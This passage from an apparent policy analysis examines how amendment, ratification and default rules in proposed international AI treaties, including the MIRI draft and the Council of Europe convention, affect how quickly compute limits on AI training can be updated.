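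That approach seems to have protected the text from sudden change. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the convention's first public draft and a revised one in February 2023, but Stoyanova found the two drafts largely similar. The major revisions came in July 2023 and concerned who the convention would cover and what rights people would have, which were more political than technical questions.

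However, general wording can weaken a treaty's protections. The early drafts gave people affected by AI systems specific rights, including access to records, review by a human and notice that they were dealing with a machine. The July 2023 draft removed these rights, along with direct regulation of private companies. Many EU governments accepted a less demanding text because they wanted more countries to join, according to Hoxtell, and because the EU's own AI Act would be stricter. Stoyanova argues that the convention's abstract duties are not necessarily weak, because they must be consistent with human rights law. Even so, a government can more easily claim to have met a general duty of transparency than a specific duty to provide records.

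Writing detailed rules earlier is not a simple solution. Hoxtell discusses the Collingridge dilemma, in which a government that regulates a technology early does not yet know its effects, while one that waits must regulate something businesses and users already depend on. Ratification delay worsens both problems, because negotiators must choose the rules at adoption, when they know less, and the rules take effect later, when change is harder.

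### Interests that change before ratification

A text can also fail because governments no longer want the deal, even if its wording is still suitable. Russia had less reason to accept the Adapted CFE Treaty in 2007 than when it signed in 1999, because it had become stronger. Fast progress in AI could produce a similar change in months. A country that was behind when it agreed to a limit may catch up and see the limit as an obstacle, and a country that has moved ahead may decide it has more to lose by stopping.

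There is not yet a clear example from AI. The United States signed the AI convention under President Joe Biden but has not ratified it. Biden's officials hoped the convention would build agreement among democracies and help in the contest with China, according to Hoxtell's interviews. The change of government in 2025 is enough to explain the lack of ratification, regardless of how AI has progressed.

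Pressure from rival alliances may have a more immediate effect. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance, in June 2026 and then became a founder of the Shanghai organisation. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that states joining the Chinese body could lose their place in the American one. The Shanghai agreement allows members to belong to both, but if the United States adopts the warning, governments that signed in July will have to weigh that risk when they decide whether to ratify.

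Changing interests can also favor ratification. A government that thought a limit unnecessary when it signed may want it after seeing what its rivals' systems can do.

### Whether alarm speeds up ratification

The best precedent for rapid action is the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), which governments negotiated after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. It opened for signature on 26 September and entered into force on 27 October. It needed the consent of only three states, and it mainly required governments to share information that most of them wanted from one another anyway. Governments alarmed by the same event can therefore bring a binding treaty into force within months if few states must consent and the duties are light.

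*人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, presents China's approval of the Shanghai agreement as the same kind of response. It argues that China acted in less than four months because cooperation on AI cannot wait. The quick approval is weak evidence of urgency, since China had many other reasons to approve an organisation it had founded.

The European convention gives less support to the idea. Portfolio describes a renewed public argument in September 2026 over whether AI could escape human control or even cause human extinction. The register showed no new ratifications by 23 October. Most parliaments need more than a few weeks to ratify a treaty, so ratifications that began in response may still appear. But the convention is about human rights and democracy and only indirectly addresses the fear of losing control of AI. Alarmed governments may prefer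 to negotiate a new agreement, which would restart the whole process.

Alarm also fades, and it tends to be strongest where the danger is visible. A government cannot count on an accident happening when its parliament has time to consider ratification.

### National law before ratification

Governments can regulate AI at home without waiting for a treaty. The EU adopted its AI Act in June 2024, before the convention opened for signature. When the EU ratified the convention in 2026, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through that law. Portfolio concludes that the EU could ratify first because it already had detailed legislation. Norway declared on signing that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to private companies as well.

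National laws can also take effect quickly. Russia's AI law, dated 26 July 2026, took effect on 1 September, according to Klerk.ru. At the faster doubling time, the length of tasks AI can complete would grow by less than a quarter in those 37 days.

The lack of a national law can hold back a treaty. The US Congress was still debating its approach while the convention was being negotiated, and American officials had no comprehensive law to guide their position. Hoxtell reports that they pressed for high-level principles and rules limited to the public sector, partly to avoid getting ahead of domestic policy. In Europe, the AI Act made ratification easier because little new legislation was needed.

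But national laws cannot replace a treaty when each government's willingness to act depends on what the others do. A parliament can repeal its own law unilaterally, and other countries have no agreed right to check how well it works. The EU could apply its emissions limits before the Doha Amendment took effect because it was prepared to meet them regardless. A government that would restrict its most advanced AI developers only if its rivals did the same cannot act early, so slow ratification delays the restriction.

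## Choosing amendment rules for an agreement on AI

No treaty yet limits how much computing power a developer may use to train an AI system. International proposals of this kind were still conceptual or in early negotiation in April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). But researchers have published draft texts with revision rules. A drafter who starts from them has to decide what goes in the main text and what in annexes, who may change each part and by what majority, and how long states have to object. The drafter also has to decide which rule applies while a change is pending and what happens if the parties cannot agree on an update.

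### What belongs in the main text

The main text should hold the provisions that ought to be hard to change, such as the treaty's purpose, the parties' basic duties and the voting rules. Numbers, lists and test methods fit better in annexes, where governments have been much more willing to accept fast amendment procedures.

It is hard to decide where in an agreement to put a limit on training compute, because the limit is both a technical figure and the main thing the parties are bargaining over. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that only four name a figure. The level above which training becomes illegal ranges from 10^24 operations in one proposal to 10^27 in two others, a thousandfold difference. States that sign amid this much disagreement will probably want to change the number soon.

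One solution is to put a range of allowed limits in the main text and the current limit in an annex. For example, the main text could allow any limit between 10^23 and 10^25 operations, and the annex could set it at 10^24. Changes within the range would follow a fast procedure, while a limit outside it would need a full amendment. Legislators approving the treaty could then see the strictest and loosest limits they were accepting.

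### Who may change the limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty with several levels of revision. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would ban developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would also prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require states to report in advance any between 10^22 and 10^24.

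A new agency would have a conference of all the parties, an Executive Council of 15 members and a Technical Secretariat under a Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat on the Executive Council, and the other ten seats would rotate among regions.

The secretariat could propose changes to definitions, compute limits and inspection methods. If the council did not reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide. Ten members would make a quorum, so six votes could change a compute limit for every party. Because no member would have a veto, a majority could overrule both the United States and China.

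If waiting posed a security risk, the Director-General could act alone and immediately change the compute limits, the size of the chip clusters that inspectors monitor, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

The majorities in this draft need some adjustment. The council could raise the compute limit for everyone by a simple majority but would need two thirds to authorise a single exception, such as a large training run for medical technology. A drafter worried about dangerous training would want to require at least two thirds for the general increase too.

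The draft keeps its figures in the main text for clarity and suggests that a real treaty might put them elsewhere. But moving the compute limit to an annex could make the limit slower to change, because only the conference of all the parties, which might meet just once a year, could revise an annex. The drafter could avoid this by also giving the council power over that annex.

### Ninety days to object

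Article XIV of the MIRI draft covers changes to the main text. Any party may propose an amendment, but at least a third of the parties must support considering it. The amendment then takes effect only when all parties have accepted it, "with no negative votes". Under the next paragraph, a proposal that the Executive Council recommends counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days.

These two rules can fit together if silence counts as acceptance. The council's recommendation would start the period for replies, and every party that did not reply in that time would have accepted. On another reading, the silence rule covers only lesser changes. Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a very similar 90-day rule, but applies it to technical and administrative changes and has a separate procedure for amendments.

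The first reading fits the MIRI text better because the council can already change technical definitions by majority, which leaves the silence rule little else to cover. But a state that disliked an amendment could argue for the second reading and claim that its silence did not bind it. One added sentence, stating that a party accepts any recommended amendment it does not reject, would prevent this dispute.

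On the first reading, the silence rule removes delay caused by inaction but keeps every party's veto. If the treaty has 100 parties and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of objecting, the chance that none objects is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Under the shipping rules on pollution, by contrast, one objection would not block an amendment.

The short deadline may also produce objections from governments that have nothing against the amendment. Few parliaments can examine a treaty change in 90 days. A government that needs legislative approval might have to object to avoid breaking its own constitution, and its objection would defeat the amendment for everyone. A longer period would help, as would a temporary reservation that delayed the amendment only for that state. Requiring several objections to block an amendment would help more but would give up unanimity.

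Article XIV does not specify what happens after an objection. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a party objects to a technical change, the proposal goes to the conference of the parties, which can still adopt it. A similar step would be useful in an AI treaty, since a government may object at first only because it wants a word changed.

### A council of two

A later version of the draft, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives most of these powers to an Executive Council that initially consists of the United States and China.

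| Question | Web draft | November 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the council | 15 members | The United States and China, with room for others |
| How compute limits change | Council majority | Technical body, subject to a veto by either member |
| Emergency changes | Immediate, for 30 days | Immediate, for 30 days |
| How the main text changes | Acceptance by every party, or 90 days without an objection to a recommended proposal | Consensus of the council |
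| Review conference | Every three years | Every three years |
| Notice of withdrawal | 12 months | 12 months |

The council is small so that it can act quickly, since fewer governments have to agree to a change. Scher and colleagues add that the consensus rule protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them. But it also makes the limits just as hard to tighten. If the two governments were in a dispute over trade or Taiwan, either could let an emergency reduction lapse after 30 days.

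The paper's rules also leave some doubt about what happens if the council does nothing. One article lets the technical body change definitions subject to a veto, so an ordinary change appears to stand unless a member blocks it. An emergency change, however, ends unless the council approves it, so a deadlock would end an emergency change but leave an ordinary one in force. Drafters should decide which result they want and use the same wording in both places.

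The council could amend the whole agreement by consensus, without the consent of the other parties. Those parties could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. The commentary refers to a high bar and "substantial support from the parties", but the article requires the support of only two. A state that disliked an amendment could leave the agreement, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters or make them inoperable.

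Both versions provide for a review conference every three years, while the non-proliferation treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention hold theirs every five. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter interval because AI changes quickly, and they say it "may need to be further shortened".

They are probably right, since the length of task that AI can complete would double five to nine times in three years at the rates used earlier. But compute limits would not have to wait for a review under either version. The interval matters more for problems the existing articles cannot handle, such as a new method of building AI that needs few specialised chips. An annual meeting would shorten the wait, as would a rule requiring a special conference when the agency's tests show a large jump in what permitted models can do.

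More frequent reviews mainly ensure that governments have to discuss the problem by a certain date. They do not guarantee agreement, as the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention found in 2001.

### Safety institutes, protocols and stages

Other proposals delegate less to a new agency. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that a network of government AI safety institutes set the compute threshold, revise it and decide how to calculate it. Models above the threshold would undergo audits during development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that development paused.

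This design builds on bodies that already test AI models. It also resembles the EU's AI Act, which leaves the revision of its compute threshold to officials. The proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review differ widely on how often to revise. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want a meeting in Geneva at least once a year, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think revision may be needed every couple of months. No procedure that requires national ratification could keep to either timetable.

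But the recommendations do not include a voting rule for the institutes. If the American institute wanted a threshold of 10^26 operations and another wanted 10^25, the treaty would need a way to choose between them. China would also have to decide who represents it, because five Chinese institutions share the work that a single institute does elsewhere.

In a framework convention, states first agree on general duties and institutions, then negotiate the details in protocols. This makes the first agreement easier to reach because governments can postpone the hardest questions. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, warn that many such conventions have been ineffective. They recommend a hybrid that sets specific obligations from the start where states already agree and leaves the rest to protocols.

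The drawback is that each protocol needs its own ratifications. Villalobos and Maas cite the Basel Convention as a hybrid, because it had detailed rules on waste shipments but left liability to a later protocol. States adopted that protocol in 1999, but it had not entered into force 25 years later. To reduce this risk, Villalobos and Maas advise listing the planned protocols in the convention, with a timetable for negotiating them. A timetable would help states adopt protocols but not ratify them. For compute limits, an annex that a council can change is a better choice than a protocol.

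*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) discusses how limits should end. It assumes an agreement among NATO members and China that caps training compute. The cap would apply immediately, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for raising it. Those conditions would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties had not accepted a set of conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

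This reverses the usual framework approach, in which the first stage has few binding limits. Finke argues that AI develops much faster than ozone damage did, so states cannot safely spend the first stage only on research. With two stages, governments might also decide now whether to stop above a certain level, without first settling what would make it safe to continue, which experts still disagree about.

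The weakness is at the end of the five years, because all the parties must agree on the conditions, and a government that wants to resume training can refuse and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke suggests that a chosen subset of the parties could approve the next stage. That would help with deadlock, but the other parties would have to trust that subset.

### How the United States could approve an agreement

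An agreement on advanced AI would achieve little without the United States, which has three main ways of joining one. The choice among them affects how quickly the country can join and how easily a later government can leave.

| Route | Approval needed | Gain in speed | Loss in durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two thirds of the senators voting | None; usually the slowest route | Least, although presidents have withdrawn from treaties without a new Senate vote |
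| Agreement approved by Congress | A majority in both houses | Fewer votes needed in the Senate, and Congress can pass the necessary domestic law in the same act | A later Congress can repeal the law |
| Executive agreement | The president's signature | Possible within days | The next president can reverse it, and it cannot override existing law |

Under the treaty route, 34 senators can defeat an agreement if all 100 vote. A majority in both houses is easier to get, although opponents in the Senate can usually force a bill to get 60 votes before a final vote. Both houses approved an arms control agreement this way in 1972, when they backed the interim agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet missile launchers. Approval by both houses can still be slow. Congress took five years to approve the IMF reform.

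An executive agreement is the quickest route but also the least secure. President Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a vote in Congress. The United States then withdrew under Trump, rejoined under Biden and gave notice of withdrawal again when Trump returned to office. A 1961 statute also restricts this route by requiring a treaty or legislation for any commitment to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way. A cap on training compute might fall under that rule if it covered military models.

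Senate consent is hard to obtain, but it does not reliably keep the United States in a treaty. The Senate had approved the 1972 treaty on missile defences, but President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002 on his own authority. A domestic statute that limits AI training would be harder to undo, because a president cannot repeal it alone. Approval by both houses of Congress may therefore be the best compromise for an AI agreement, provided that the same act puts the limits into American law.

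Congress's approval should also cover later changes to the limits, or each change could have to go back to Congress. The wording needs care because in 2006 a federal appeals court refused to treat a decision by the Montreal Protocol's parties, on permitted uses of a pesticide, as enforceable American law. The court saw a constitutional problem in letting an international body make such law. Congress could avoid much of this problem by authorising the commerce secretary to adopt each new limit within a stated range. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI let the commerce secretary revise a reporting threshold, but the order depended on the president alone, and Trump revoked it in January 2025.

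### Lowering a compute limit

To illustrate the effect of these choices, suppose a treaty with 100 parties bans training runs above 10^25 operations. Over the next year, developers become three times as efficient, so a run at the limit achieves what would have taken 3 × 10^25 operations when the treaty began. To restore the original strictness, the parties adopt a limit one third as high, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

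How well the cut works depends on how quickly it takes effect. The table shows how much looser than intended the new limit would be on its first day. For ratification by three quarters of the parties, it uses the 4.4-year median that Mazzega found for environmental treaties, which is probably optimistic. The faster case assumes that efficiency improves sixfold each year and that the limit is cut to a sixth of its previous level.

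| Procedure | Who has to act | Delay after adoption | Looseness at threefold a year | Looseness at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification | 75 of the 100 parties | 4.4 years | About 130 times | About 2,800 times |
| Tacit acceptance on the shipping model | Only states that object | 16 months | 4.3 times | 11 times |
| Tacit acceptance with a 90-day deadline | Only states that object | 90 days | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
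| Delegation to a council | A majority of the council | 30 days | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

If the cut required ratification, it would be meaningless by the time it applied. Tacit acceptance on the shipping model would also be too slow. The existing limit would be three times too loose when the parties voted to cut it, and the new limit would be 4.3 times too loose when it took effect. Any procedure that takes more than a year would leave the parties worse off than on the day they voted.

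They could compensate by adopting a deeper cut. With a 16-month delay and threefold gains, the limit would have to fall to about a thirteenth of its old level to be right when it took effect. But this relies on a forecast, and if progress slowed, the new limit would be much stricter than intended.

The result also depends on how fast efficiency improves under the treaty. The MIRI drafts would ban research into better training methods, which should slow improvement. If efficiency grew by only 50% a year, the new limit would be about six times too loose by the time it was ratified, but 1.7 times too loose if it took effect through tacit acceptance after 16 months. Tacit acceptance would then be tolerable, but ratification would still be a poor choice.

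Until a lower limit takes effect, the old one applies, and developers have a reason to start large training runs before the change. The parties can reduce this incentive by agreeing to apply the lower limit provisionally from the day of adoption. The Director-General's emergency power in the MIRI draft would have a similar effect, but it lasts only 30 days. If states had 90 days to object, the limit would rise again for the last 60 days unless the council intervened, so an interim measure should last at least as long as the objection period.

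The draft deals better with a rush before the treaty itself takes effect. It caps further training of finished models, including those that already exist, at 10^23 operations per run. Under this cap, a company could keep and use a powerful model that it had finished just in time, but it could not legally improve it much.

### Objections to delegation

Delegation performs best in the example because it requires the least from the parties, which is also the main complaint against it. Under tacit acceptance a government can object, but under the MIRI web draft a state without a council seat can neither vote on the compute limit nor opt out of it. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and thinks a state with too little freedom under an agreement is more likely to break it.

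Setting a range in the main text partly answers this objection, because each parliament would have approved the limits of the council's power. The treaty could also let a third of the parties overturn a change within a few months, with the new limit applying in the meantime. This would keep the speed of delegation and give states outside the council back some control. It would not satisfy a government that objects to any outside body regulating its companies, but that government would probably not join the treaty.

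Another fear is that one interest could capture the technical body. AI companies have much of the relevant expertise, and many of the body's staff would probably come from them. Finke expects companies to put substantial effort into meeting the conditions for looser limits, regardless of what those conditions were meant to achieve. Others might try to keep restrictions that were no longer necessary. Scher and colleagues have the same concern about overzealous officials. In their version, the council's members also fund the technical body, so its budget would depend on the two governments it monitors most closely.

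Broader funding, published test results and limits on moving between the agency and the industry would help. Voting rules can also make capture less harmful. If the council could tighten the limit by a simple majority but needed two thirds to loosen it, companies would have more trouble getting it loosened. However, an unnecessary restriction would also last longer. This is a sensible trade for anyone who thinks a dangerous model could do irreversible harm, but it is much less attractive to a government that considers the danger speculative and expects the restriction to reduce economic growth.

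The hardest objection to answer is that the states with the most advanced AI can leave the agreement. Some researchers hope that technology will reduce this problem. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices on AI chips that would enforce agreed rules and could receive updates. States could then deal with new problems "without needing to renegotiate a new treaty", although the paper acknowledges a significant potential for abuse. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, no existing mechanism is reliable enough for this.

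*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) concedes that nothing in the system could stop a country that makes its own chips from producing them without such devices. The parties would therefore have to renegotiate the thresholds for unprotected chips continuously. The hardware might make compliance easier to check, but changing the thresholds would remain about as hard politically.

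Exit rules involve a similar compromise, because a shorter notice period would make joining easier but would make a withdrawal more dangerous for the other parties. The MIRI drafts require 12 months' notice, which gives the other parties time to react. Finke recommends four months, so that a party can respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. Four months is roughly the fastest time in which anyone has built a leading AI data centre, and it is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 agreements.

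The leading states will probably join only if they have a veto, as they do in the paper version. Under the web draft they could lose a vote on a matter of national security, and they would know this before signing. But a veto lets any of them block updates to the limit, so the drafter also has to decide what happens to the limit when the parties cannot agree.

### Limits that tighten or lapse by default

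Most treaties keep the old rule in force when the parties fail to agree on a new one. For a compute limit, this favours governments that want weaker controls, because a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. They can weaken the controls by blocking updates, without proposing to relax anything. A different default would change who benefits from a deadlock.

| If the parties agree on nothing | Effect on AI training | Who gains from blocking |
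|---|---|---|
| The limit stays the same | Gradually less restricted | States that want weaker limits |
| The agreement expires | No longer restricted | States that want no limits |
| The limit falls each year | As restricted as before, or more so | States that want stricter limits |

Expiry dates have many precedents and are easy to verify. Finke acknowledges that they also have drawbacks. Developers who expect an agreement to end can prepare for the date, and the renewal vote gives them an obvious target for lobbying. An agreement can also expire before its replacement takes effect. The 1991 START treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union expired in December 2009, and its successor, New START, entered into force only in February 2011, so for 14 months there were no treaty inspections of the two largest nuclear arsenals. New START has since expired as well.

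An expiry date puts pressure on governments that value the agreement, as it did with the CFE flank agreement in 1997. It works badly when the government that has not consented would welcome an end to the limits.

Under the third default, the compute limit would fall automatically each year unless the parties voted to hold it. If the limit began at 10^24 operations and fell to a third of its value each year, it would be about 3.7 × 10^22 after three years. If efficiency tripled each year, the limit would stay as strict as it was at the start. The parties would have consented to the whole schedule in advance, so no government would have to ratify the yearly reductions. The Montreal Protocol uses fixed schedules of this kind to phase out chemicals.

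The schedule could still be wrong. If efficiency only doubled each year, a run at the limit after three years would achieve about 30 per cent of what the parties had originally allowed. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, the run would achieve eight times what they had allowed. The council would need the power to correct the schedule, and the treaty should set a floor so that a long deadlock did not eventually lead to a ban on ordinary research. The floor could be the 10^22 operations below which the MIRI drafts require no approval.

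Defaults also matter in daily administration. Under the MIRI web draft, a state that reports a planned training run may treat 30 days of silence from the agency as approval. This protects developers from bureaucratic delay, but a short-staffed agency could approve runs that nobody had examined. The agency can extend the period by giving notice, a reasonable safeguard if it has enough staff to use it.

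Automatic tightening would probably be harder to negotiate than an expiry date, because states with strong AI industries would know they could no longer benefit from delay. They could still withdraw, so the annual cuts would have to be small enough, and the council's power to pause them credible enough, that these states would rather stay and argue about the next step.
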